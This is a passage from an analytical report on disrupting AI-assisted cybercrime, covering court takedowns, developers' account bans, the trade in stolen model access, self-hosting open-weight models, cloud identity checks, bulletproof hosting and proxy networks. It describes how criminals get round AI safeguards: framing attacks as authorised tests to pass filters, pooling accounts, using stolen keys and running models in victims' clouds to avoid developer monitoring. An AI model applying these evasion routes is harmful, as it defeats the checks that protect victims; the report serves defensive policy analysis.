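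A second takedown can be slow even when investigators already know the target. Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based business, used bots to create hundreds of millions of fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft seized its websites on 13 December 2023 (National Law Review, *Kudos to Microsoft's Takedown of Storm-1152*, 2023). On 29 January 2024, a blog post announced a new site with essentially the same services, according to CyberScoop. Cahill (2024), Microsoft's law firm, reported on 31 July that it had obtained a second court order and that Microsoft had seized the new site.

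If those dates are close to when the sites closed and opened, Storm-1152 was offline for 47 days and then ran for about six months, so it was offline for 20% of that cycle. If it had restarted in one day and the legal delay had been the same, it would have been offline for about 0.5% of the cycle. The owners also ignored the first order, which forbade restarting, so the order itself had little effect on people outside the court's reach.

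AI can speed up parts of an investigation. Before the June 2026 action against Amadey and StealC, Microsoft's investigators analysed malware code by asking the company's Copilot assistant questions in plain English. Work that would have taken hours or days took minutes, and they found that the two tools relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft's lawyers could then treat both as one conspiracy under an American law against organised crime, and the company disrupted more than 200 command servers in one action.

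But many steps in an investigation have to follow one another, so saving time on one may not help much. Suppose a case takes 300 days, ten of which are spent analysing malware. Finishing the analysis instantly would shorten the case by only about 3%. The criminal in the earlier example gained far more from automation because he was rebuilding the parts of his operation at the same time. For police to gain as much, they would also need faster ways to map servers, get evidence from abroad and obtain court orders.

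Getting evidence from abroad seriously slows investigations. Europol says that investigators have no automated way to report malicious domains and depend on slow requests between national courts. Criminals take advantage of the time between registering a domain and losing it. Each extra country they route traffic through can require another request, and the company holding the data may delete it before investigators ask for it. Europol calls the growing difference in pace between criminals and police a "velocity gap".

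### Faster court orders and automatic notices

Courts can move much faster once they have approved a case. Richard Boscovich, who leads the legal strategy of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, says his team found it too slow to return to court each time state-backed hackers registered new domains. The team instead asked judges to appoint a monitor to stay with the case, an arrangement he says is mainly used in divorces. If a new domain meets criteria the court has already set, the monitor can hold a hearing by telephone within 24 to 48 hours.

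This could bring the pace of strikes close to what the model requires. If investigators find a replacement domain in six hours and get a hearing in 24, the operation runs for 30 hours between strikes. If it takes a day to restart, it is offline 44% of the time. An operation that took as long to restart as Emotet did would be offline for the same share of the time if police struck it once a year. If finding the domain takes five days and getting a hearing takes two, the operation with the one-day restart is offline 12% of the time.

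Those results assume that a restart still takes a day. An operator whose agents switch to a spare domain within ten minutes would be offline for about 0.6% of the time even at the faster pace. The monitor also has no power over a foreign registrar that refuses to obey an American court.

Microsoft has a second method that usually avoids court. Its investigators look for signs that malware uses Microsoft's programming interfaces, the code through which other programs work with its software. They then send a copyright notice to the company hosting the command server. The penalties in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act give that company a strong reason to act at once. Microsoft calls this method "Statutory Automated Disruption" and describes it as repeatable.

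Boscovich bases the method on Google v. Oracle, a 2021 case in which, he says, US courts ruled that such interfaces can be copyrighted. The Supreme Court assumed this without deciding it, and ruled for Google because its copying was fair use. A hosting company might therefore be able to contest a notice, though few would want to defend a criminal's server in court. The larger weakness is that the American law doesn't bind companies in other countries, so Microsoft can only pass its notices to foreign registries and security companies and hope they act.

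The US government's cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promises to go further by using AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted by Just Security. The strategy is only seven pages long, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). Five days after its release, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the promised action plan did not appear to have come out with it. The strategy therefore doesn't show how many more takedowns the government could carry out.

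It also encourages private companies to find and disrupt hostile networks. That could add many investigators, but American law generally prohibits a company from breaking into systems other than its own, as Crowell & Moring's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Seek to Deter Adversaries* points out. The Congressional Research Service lists what Congress would have to settle first, including who would vet the companies, approve their targets and pay if they hit the wrong one.

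### The risk to innocent users

A hasty takedown can cut off ordinary users, as happened in 2014. Microsoft obtained a court order giving it authority over 23 domains belonging to No-IP, whose customers use its web addresses to reach their own computers. Criminals were using some of those addresses to control two kinds of malware, Jenxcus and Bladabindi. The takedown caused outages for millions of people, and Microsoft called it off, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft calls halt to cybercrime ring takedown following website outages*.

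No-IP said it could have helped. Its spokeswoman told Krebs on Security (2014) that the company normally answered complaints within 24 hours, but that Microsoft first raised its concerns when the chief executive was served with the order at his front door at 7 a.m. on 30 June. Microsoft had told the court that No-IP consistently failed to prevent abuse despite published reports of it.

Secrecy stops criminals from moving everything before a takedown, but it also excludes the people best able to spot a mistake. A company like No-IP could have told a judge which addresses belonged to ordinary customers. Faster hearings and automatic notices leave even less time for anyone to object.

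More strikes also mean more mistakes, even if each strike is very accurate. Europol counted over 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Hitting each of 120 operations 162 times a year would take more than 19,000 strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hit an innocent system, there would be about 19 mistakes a year, any of which could involve a supplier with millions of users.

The quickest way to remove a resource that criminals share is often to remove it for everyone. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control order, in force when they wrote in July 2026, that told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and effectively disabled them for all customers. Although the order wasn't a takedown, it shows that a government can abruptly cut off a widely used model if it accepts the harm to legitimate users.

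### What the model leaves out

In the model, each day offline prevents a day of crime. But someone using agents may be able to make up for lost time by running twice as many, while a human crew can't easily work twice as hard. The attacker who targeted online retailers launched 105 projects in less than a week. If a takedown had stopped him for a day, he could have launched the missing 20 or so later, provided he had enough money for model usage and enough targets. The takedown would then have only delayed the attacks.

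Restart times also change as both sides learn. Booter operators seem to have got new sites working faster after the May 2023 seizures than after those of December 2022. They had also begun to move their domains out of American reach. They had registered 88% of the domains seized in December through US companies, but only 69% of those seized in May, though the May seizures covered just 13 domains.

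Police got faster as well. Less than five months passed between those two rounds, compared with four years between the 2018 and 2022 seizures. They may also need less time for a second strike if the first gave them customer records, payment details or a map of the servers. A model with fixed L and R can't show which side is improving faster.

The most important omission is that a strike can end an operation for good. Suppose each strike has a 5% chance of leading police to someone the operation can't replace. On average, the twentieth strike would then end it. That would take about 20 years of running time at one strike a year, but less than two at one a month. Frequent strikes could therefore be worthwhile even if each interrupts the operation for only an hour, because every restart gives the operator another chance to make a mistake.

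That chance probably changes from one strike to the next. The less determined operators tend to leave first, as they seem to have done after the first round of booter seizures. The chance may be close to zero for an operator whose government won't arrest him, however many mistakes he makes.

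## Can model developers and computing suppliers cut criminal agents off?

Everyone who kept a copy of ARTEX after its withdrawal still needed access to a language model. Language models run on specialised chips, usually graphics processors. Chip makers sell these to cloud companies, which rent them out or run models on them. A criminal's agent sends its requests to those machines over the internet. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve the criminal. The best-documented refusals come from model developers, which close the accounts of people they catch.

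### What developers report about their bans

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some that ran scams, hacking and covert political campaigns. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of bans was higher, because the analysis excludes accounts whose activity the researchers couldn't classify in enough detail.

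Developers find these accounts with automated filters and through investigators, who also use outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Cambodian scam network. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that Russian-speaking criminals posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

The number of bans, like the number of arrests, is a measure of enforcement activity, not its effect. Evidence about what banned users did next comes from a few cases. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Aur0ra's operators added models from other companies, so a ban by one developer would not have stopped them.

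Some criminals prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini model to work out how to operate the infected phone. Its operators could send the malware a new Gemini access key without reinstalling it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had linked to the malware, but the operators could have recovered from losing a single key almost at once.

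The same report describes two groups linked to China that were trying to get accounts in bulk. One tried to use a script that registers premium accounts automatically. The other used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so its programs could use them all through one connection.

When an operator pools accounts, closing them all at once disrupts him more than closing them one at a time. Suppose he keeps 20 accounts and each lasts ten days on average before the developer closes it. He needs two new accounts a day, which a script can register, and his agents never have to stop. If the developer links the 20 accounts and closes them all at once, the agents stop until the operator replaces them. Google recommends looking for network data that reveals pooling software, which could make such joint bans easier.

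Developers can also refuse particular requests. Anthropic's most capable models have filters that block prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. A criminal who opens a new account meets the same filters, so restarting doesn't help him. Filters are less reliable for tasks that both attackers and defenders perform, and Aur0ra's operators exploited this by describing their attacks as authorised tests. Anthropic therefore sends some of these requests through a programme that verifies security professionals.

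Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports finding no malicious hacking on the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards make these models much less useful for such hacking. However, the company can only report the misuse it detects, and fewer criminals had the chance to try Mythos because access was restricted.

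### The trade in stolen access

A program usually identifies itself to a commercial model with an API key, a long password that the developer also uses to work out whom to bill. A criminal who steals a key gets free use of the model, and his requests appear to come from the key's owner. He can also sell the key. Banning the criminal's own account doesn't stop him, because he is using a customer's. The developer has to tell his requests apart from the customer's, and cancelling the key may also interrupt the customer's business.

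Anthropic reports that a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. He wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and spread his requests across those that worked. He targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14.

Criminals can also steal new keys during their attacks, giving them access to a model for the next attack. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal switched his attacks to a victim's keys as soon as he had them. He then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

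Some owners learn that their key was stolen only when the bill arrives. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect billed $25,000 and an organisation billed nearly $1 million. A spending limit on each key would have capped both losses and cut the thieves off when they reached it.

Much of the stolen access comes from infostealers, the password-stealing malware that police have targeted in Operation Endgame. Kirk's team examined data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained dozens of working API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for AI and other technology companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies it may not need the password. Police who take down an infostealer may therefore reduce the supply of stolen AI access, though nobody seems to have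 measured this.

Resellers also get access by abusing free offers. One service, Poison Claude, collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers and used them to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models. A configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. An AI video company that offered free trials received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from just 251 internet addresses.

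Most people who use such services are probably not hackers. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding assistants into a service other programs can use. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026, and the most popular had 75,841 stars on GitHub, about four times as many as the English translation of ARTEX. The researchers could examine the terms of 62 AI services, 58 of which prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

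*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand for unofficial resellers partly to researchers who can't afford the official price or live where developers don't sell their models. These customers keep resellers in business, and their requests make those from criminals harder to spot.

It is unclear whether bans are making access harder to get. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Google attributes the increase to rising demand, but bans could also have caused it by making accounts scarcer. Stolen access still costs much less than the official price. Techzine reports discounts of 40% to 60%, and Kirk found some of 70% to 90%. A criminal who loses his paid account may therefore save money by switching to stolen access.

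A criminal who buys access from a reseller may be cheated. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access but secretly passed customers' requests to another model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins for resale. Police could exploit the distrust that such scams create, as the National Crime Agency did with its fake booter sites, and a warning about the scams would also reach honest customers.

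### Microsoft's lawsuit

In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139, which it accuses of using stolen customer keys to sell access to its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that some defendants supplied the software and the stolen keys, and others used them to make thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

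According to the complaint, the group's members also had versions of their relay software for Google's cloud and for several other companies' AI services. Even if Microsoft had blocked all stolen access to its own systems, the group could still have sold access to other companies' models.

Microsoft brought claims under American laws on hacking, copyright, trademarks and organised crime. It named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails* (2025), Microsoft withheld the names of two members in Florida and Illinois to protect criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the group to police in the United States and abroad.

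Unlike an account ban, the lawsuit could attach a real name to an online alias. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Continues Crackdown On Global GenAI Cybercrime Network* reports that the complaint caused a stir inside the group. This resembles the reaction of Hive's affiliates to the FBI's announcement, but alarm in a chat channel doesn't show how much stolen access the group sold afterwards. An American judgment is also hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

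### Do open-weight models make bans useless?

All these measures depend on the criminal using a model that somebody else controls. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, argues that they fail once the criminal runs an open-weight model himself, because he then has no account to suspend and no developer sees his requests. Vehent describes account bans as "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". Vehent advises companies to rely instead on strict access rules and on spotting combinations of small warning signs in their own systems.

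Vehent's reasoning is sound for attackers who run the model on their own machines, but most of his examples don't fit that description. The man suspected of attacking the South Korean banks used an open-weight DeepSeek model, but probably rented it through a reseller. Vehent also cites PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. It sent requests to an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, which could have blocked them.

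Other evidence suggests that attackers often prefer renting models to running their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that a criminal AI tool advertised as independent relied on commercial models. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described operators in China who disguised their location to use ChatGPT, although they could have run Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI could not tell why they chose ChatGPT. These operators were spreading propaganda, and hackers may choose differently because they have more to fear from a developer reading their requests.

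Vehent's best example is a group linked to China that appears to have run open-weight models inside its victims' cloud accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that this kept the group's requests away from model developers' monitoring. The victim or the cloud company could shut down the machines running the models, but only after noticing the activity.

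Refusing service achieves less with an open-weight model than with a closed one, even when a company hosts the open-weight model. An operator banned by Anthropic has to switch to a different model, which may be worse at the job or need changes to his playbook. If a company hosting an open-weight model bans him, he can rent the same model from another host, and his agents should work as before once he changes the address and key. Vehent is partly right even about rented models, because popular open-weight ones have too many suppliers for any single host to be a chokepoint.

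| How the operator gets a model | Who can cut him off | What he needs to restart |
|---|---|---|
| His own account with a developer | The developer | Another account, or another model |
| A stolen key | The developer or the key's owner | Another key |
| An open-weight model rented from a host | The host | An account with another host |
| An open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud company | Chips elsewhere and a copy of the model |
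| An open-weight model in a victim's cloud account | The victim or the cloud company | Another victim |
| An open-weight model on his own chips | Police who find the machine | New chips and a copy of the model |

### What it costs to run a model yourself

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and the chips have to hold all of them:

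Memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The French company Mistral released the open-weight model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. At eight bits each, the parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs eight of them to hold the model. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the work in progress.

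Rental prices vary widely. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, the eight chips cost $24 an hour, $576 a day or about $17,300 a month. Compressing the model to four bits per parameter would halve the memory it needs and might halve the bill, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

An established criminal could afford to rent the eight chips. The attacker who targeted online retailers launched 105 projects in six days, at about $25 each. Assuming the chips could have handled all the work, renting them for that time would have cost $3,456, or about $33 a project. He would have paid about $8 more per project, and no model developer would have been watching him.

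Renting chips to run a model is harder to justify for someone who attacks only occasionally. The chips cost the same when they sit idle, whereas a company that hosts models charges for the text his agents read and write. He would also have to set up and maintain the system. This may be why many attackers use hosted models despite the risk of a ban.

If a cloud company cuts a criminal off, he could restart quickly from a saved copy of the model. Copying 1,000 gigabytes to new machines over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and he then has to load the model onto the chips. Finding a company with eight chips available and persuading it to accept him as a customer would probably take longer.

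Smaller models need much less. PROMPTSTEAL used a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card made for video games. The Russian hackers could have run it on a desktop computer, so they presumably used Hugging Face because it was convenient.

The cost barrier is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost after t years is

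Future cost = cost today ÷ 13ᵗ

The cost halves roughly every three months. If the trend continued and applied to self-hosting, the work that costs $17,300 a month today would cost about $1,330 a month after one year and $100 a month after two.

The rent on an H200 will probably fall much more slowly than that. Much of the improvement comes from smaller models that match what larger ones could do earlier, so the criminal would save by renting fewer chips. Defenders also improve while a benchmark stays the same, so an agent that can break into a typical company today might fail in two years. The need for expensive chips is therefore more likely to delay criminals' use of the newest abilities than to prevent it permanently.

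### Identity checks for people who rent chips

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and governments have considered a similar duty for cloud companies. In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order telling the US Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would require companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to have a procedure for verifying the customer's identity.

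The proposal also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models that could help hackers. This requirement came from an order President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect, but companies don't have to follow a rule that is only proposed.

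Rules on large training runs would not catch the criminals described here, who use models that others have already trained. Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Eight H200s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second at eight-bit precision, so even at full speed they would take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 6.25 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 200 years

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which the same machines would reach in about 20 years. The Act's extra duties apply to model developers and don't require cloud companies to check who is renting their chips.

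The identity checks in the American proposal would have covered small rentals too, but only those by foreigners. To know which customers are foreign, a company has to check everyone or trust what they enter on a form. That may be why the US order barring foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Csernatoni and Pawlak describe, ended up disabling both models for everyone.

India went further in 2022, requiring cloud and virtual-server companies to record customers' verified names and addresses and their reasons for renting, whatever the size of the rental. The companies had to keep these records for at least five years.

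An identity check won't stop someone who uses another person's account. In April 2026 an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense. If the cloud company had checked that account, it would have found a genuine business. Criminals can also defeat the checks themselves. The man who attacked 30 AI companies ran fake verification pages, which let him take over accounts after their owners had proved their identity.

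Checking customers when they ask for many more graphics processors might work better. Cloud companies usually limit how many an account can use, and an attacker in one of Google's cases tried to get a victim's limit raised. A phone call to a contact the company already had on file could have exposed him. Checking only these requests would also affect far fewer customers than checking everyone who opens an account.

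### Privacy and competition

Identity checks would create records linking people to the servers they rent. A repressive government could demand these records to find a dissident who runs a private website, and thieves could steal them. Supporters of the checks can reply that cloud companies already hold most customers' payment details, and that a rule covering only powerful chips would affect few private individuals, because they rarely rent eight H200s. A company could also delete the identity documents after checking them and keep only a confirmation that it had done so.

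That compromise would become less effective as models improve. If one chip could soon do what eight do now, a rule for eight-chip rentals would miss most criminal use. Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit, but that would reduce the privacy of more students, hobbyists and small businesses, whose names would be collected. The rule would still miss a growing share of criminals, because no limit on rentals would cover agents run on a gaming computer at home.

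Cloud companies could also lose customers to countries without such rules. After India adopted its rule, which also covered virtual private networks (VPNs), several VPN companies removed their servers from the country and served Indian customers from abroad. Moving a large cluster of advanced chips is harder, but a customer who needs only eight can rent them almost anywhere. An agreement among the main countries that host such chips would reduce the business lost this way, though any country that stayed out would gain customers.

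The checks would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost every company $500,000 a year, it would take 5% of revenue from a company with $10 million in sales and 0.005% from one with $10 billion. A shared verification service could narrow the gap. Exempting small companies could too, but criminals would then know which companies rent out computing without checks.

Developers' verification programmes can also shut out honest users. An established security firm can easily prove that its work is legitimate, but an independent tester may have no employer to vouch for him. If a developer turns him away, he can use an open-weight model instead, as a criminal can. The developer would then have lost an honest customer without making the criminal's work any harder.

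Identity checks may do more to help investigators after an attack than to prevent one. A verified name could lead police to a careless criminal who rented chips himself, much as the open folders led CrowdStrike to the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks. But if he used stolen access, the name on file would belong to another victim.

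## Do hosting, domain names and network addresses still bind?

A criminal with plenty of stolen model access still has to connect his agents to their victims. The software that coordinates the agents needs a computer, though an ordinary rented server is enough if the model runs elsewhere. Malware on a victim's machine may need a command server, and a fraud or payment page needs a domain name. The agents' traffic also has to come from internet addresses that the victim's security software won't immediately block.

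Some infrastructure is much easier to replace than the rest. Trend Micro notes that scanning networks or sending phishing emails takes only short-lived servers, while back-end systems need reliable hosting, which criminals hide behind a series of relays. Some attacks don't need a domain. JADEPUFFER's ransom notes listed an email address for victims to write to, so there was no payment site to seize.

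### The disconnection of McColo

In 2008 one Californian company, McColo, hosted the command servers of six major botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) describes how complaints achieved little until a Washington Post investigation reached the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew their service on 11 November.

The infected computers could no longer receive instructions, so they stopped sending spam. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* estimates that delivery attempts fell by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low ones came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it. At a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, Clayton found that emails to non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

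Four days after the disconnection, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another network for a few hours. The infected computers immediately began sending spam again. They were still set to contact command servers at McColo's addresses, so once that connection closed too, the gangs had to infect new computers with malware that used other addresses.

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam started to rise after two weeks but took four months to return to its old level. Data from Edwards and colleagues suggests a faster rebound, but it comes from a single spam trap, while Martin's figures come from Google's email service. Google's researchers believed spammers were adapting by building sturdier botnets that sent less, or by running botnets below capacity to avoid attention.

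### Inside a bulletproof host

Ten years later, bulletproof hosting had spread across hundreds of ordinary companies. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police took down MaxiDed, a major bulletproof host, and seized more than seven years of its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the business from those records.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 merchants offered servers from legitimate hosting companies. It took 20% of each sale and had no network of its own. Listings stated which kinds of abuse the merchant would allow. The servers that customers bought for abuse came from 394 companies. Fifteen of these supplied half the servers, but they were not a chokepoint because the merchants could have switched to any of the others.

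The hosting companies would also have struggled to spot MaxiDed. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable companies, and the public address records listed a downstream customer in only 24% of cases and never listed MaxiDed. Removing the two merchants who offered 89% of the packages that allowed abuse would have hurt MaxiDed's business, but even its customers didn't know that the merchants existed.

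Supply was so plentiful that customers bought only about 20% of the packages that allowed abuse. They paid little extra for these packages. The median monthly price of a dedicated server was $146 with abuse allowed and $95 without. For a virtual server, which is a share of a larger machine, the prices were $35 and $25.

MaxiDed had 6,782 paying customers, and about two-thirds of them bought at least one server that allowed abuse. They paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut the server down, so they treated servers as disposable. Customers with the riskiest packages typically rented for 31 days at about $174 a month. Hosting companies ended 19% of these rentals early, at a median cost to the customer of six days. The average loss per rental was therefore roughly

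0.19 × 6 × (174 ÷ 31) = $6.40

This leaves out the customer's time. MaxiDed charged extra to reinstall a server's software and move files to a new machine, routine work that an agent could do.

MaxiDed was more fragile than its supply of servers. It took in $3.4 million over the whole period and had about $280,000 left after paying merchants and hosting companies, before any salaries. If those payments had been 9% higher, they would have used up all its revenue. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that a credible threat of prosecution could raise such a firm's costs by forcing it to hide.

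MaxiDed's accounts also give a reason for doubt, because they suggest that owners who need servers for another crime may tolerate losses that would close an ordinary business. MaxiDed lost about $491,000 between January 2017 and May 2018 but stayed open until police closed it. Its operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major source of child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million but left $399,123 of its bills to MaxiDed unpaid. Even if DepFile had paid in full, MaxiDed would have lost about $92,000 over those 17 months.

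### Sanctions on hosting companies

Some bulletproof hosts control their own networks, and governments have tried to cut them off from money and suppliers. American sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, but they don't switch off its servers.

In early 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, for helping ransomware groups such as LockBit, The Hacker News (2025) reports. It sanctioned another, Aeza Group, that July. By 20 July, less than three weeks later, the security firm Silent Push saw Aeza's address ranges moving to a network run by a company called Hypercore. The Treasury took until November, about four months, to sanction Hypercore as a front for Aeza, along with front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to The Record. The European Union had still not sanctioned Aeza when the investigative news site VSquare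 asked about it some time after November.

Also in November, the UK government sanctioned Aeza, the Russian host Media Land, a related company called ML.Cloud and four people. The National Crime Agency predicts in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the measures against Media Land will make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. Nobody seems to have published measurements of what Media Land's or Zservers' customers did next.

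The best-documented case is Stark Industries, a British-registered host with Moldovan owners. The pro-Russian network NoName057(16) used it for large attacks on websites. The dates up to June 2025 come from Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Most of Stark's Russian address ranges move to UFO Hosting, a new company in Russia |
| 8 May 2025 | Radio Free Europe reports that Stark's owners are on a leaked draft of EU sanctions |
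| 13–16 May 2025 | Stark's network passes to a new Moldovan entity |
| 20 May 2025 | The EU sanctions Stark and its owners |
| 29 May 2025 | Stark's parent company becomes THE.Hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans |
| 24 June 2025 | WorkTitans gets its own network number |
| August–November 2025 | Malicious traffic moves from the old network to WorkTitans |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers |

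Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", saying they caused no significant or lasting interruption. The leak gave Stark's owners 12 days' warning, but it can't explain the transfers in April. The owners may have expected sanctions by then or had another reason to reorganise.

The Dutch action went further because investigators took the machines. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reproduces a message telling customers that their data was lost and could not be recovered. WorkTitans reached the rest of the internet only through another Dutch company, MIRhosting, which suspended its service after the arrests. MIRhosting's founder, one of the two men arrested, denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions took effect. No measurements of attacks after the seizure seem to be public. An operator with a backup could have rented servers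 elsewhere, and had already had a year of service since the sanctions.

Recorded Future argues that such sanctions won't work unless RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also intervenes. Hosts like Stark can rename themselves quickly because they keep control of their addresses. RIPE NCC is a chokepoint because a European host can't invent new addresses. But to stop the April transfers, it would have had to act against a company that nobody had yet sanctioned. Withdrawing addresses would also disconnect any honest customers using them.

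### Domain names

A registrar sells domain names, and a registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. Either can stop a name from working, but the owner can buy another within minutes. If a domain costs $10, buying a new one every day would cost about $300 a month.

Most of the measured effects come from police seizures. When police seized booter domains in December 2022, most visitors did not follow the sites to their new addresses. Vu and colleagues found that a second round of seizures, in May 2023, cut visits to the replacement domains by a further 70%, but this time the traffic recovered after two weeks. Customers who had already found a site after one seizure may have known where to look.

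A phishing gang depends less on a familiar address than a booter does, because it can put a new one in its next batch of emails. It can also switch to a domain ending that American courts can't easily reach, as Tycoon2FA did. There seem to be no published studies of how much crime registrars prevent when they suspend domain names themselves.

### Networks of home connections

A residential proxy relays a customer's traffic through a phone, television or router in somebody's home, so to a company under attack the traffic appears to come from that household. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) explains that defenders can often link a data-centre address to a hosting company, but find it hard to tell proxy traffic from ordinary browsing. Many device owners don't know they are taking part, because the proxy code comes inside an unrelated app.

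In January 2026 Google used a court order to seize dozens of domains that ran IPIDEA's proxy network, and removed hundreds of apps containing IPIDEA's code from Android. IPIDEA, a Chinese company, ran the network under 13 brand names, and it was one of the largest of its kind. Google had seen more than 550 threat groups using the network in one week that month, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*.

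The only figure for the effect comes from a weak source, the unsigned website uinat. It reports that the network shrank by about 40%, leaving about 5 million devices connected. Those numbers are at least consistent with an earlier daily average of about 8.5 million, measured by the network company Lumen.

In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, another proxy service, and to Popa, the botnet of at least two million devices behind it. KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that Google saw 316 threat groups apparently using NetNut in one week in June. Five months after the action against IPIDEA, hundreds of groups were apparently using another large supplier, although some may have used NetNut before then. Google Cloud says the operation reduced NetNut's pool of devices "by millions", but gives no more precise figure.

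Many proxy brands resell NetNut's network, so one action against it could affect all of them. Wes (2026), in *[FORECAST] NetNut/Popa was a capacity disruption, not just a botnet takedown*, points out that the same capacity could come back through resellers or competitors, because attackers need working home IP addresses and don't care whose they are.

New network addresses are easy to find. The tracking company Spur found proxy code in 42% of the apps available for LG televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung televisions. Europol warns that if criminals hijacked a device through a security flaw, the flaw is probably still there after a takedown, so another group can take over the same device.

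A small network can also be valuable. SocksEscort sold access to about 369,000 addresses over several years, but offered only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026. The next month, police took down 34 of its domains and 23 servers, according to Particle.news' *Global Operation Disrupts SocksEscort Proxy Botnet, Seizes 34 Domains and $3.5 Million*. SocksEscort's operators would need far fewer devices to rebuild than IPIDEA's operators would.

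### Do agents change the balance?

Agents can shorten the time an operation takes to move to a new host. If a hosting company acts on a complaint after 24 hours, and an agent needs half an hour to open an account elsewhere and restore its files, the operation is offline for 2% of the time (0.5 ÷ 24.5). If nine in ten hosts recognised the operation and turned it away, the agent would need ten attempts on average, or five hours, and the operation would be offline for 17% of the time (5 ÷ 29). To save time, the agent could apply to ten hosts at once, but a burst of near-identical applications would be easy to spot if the hosts compared records.

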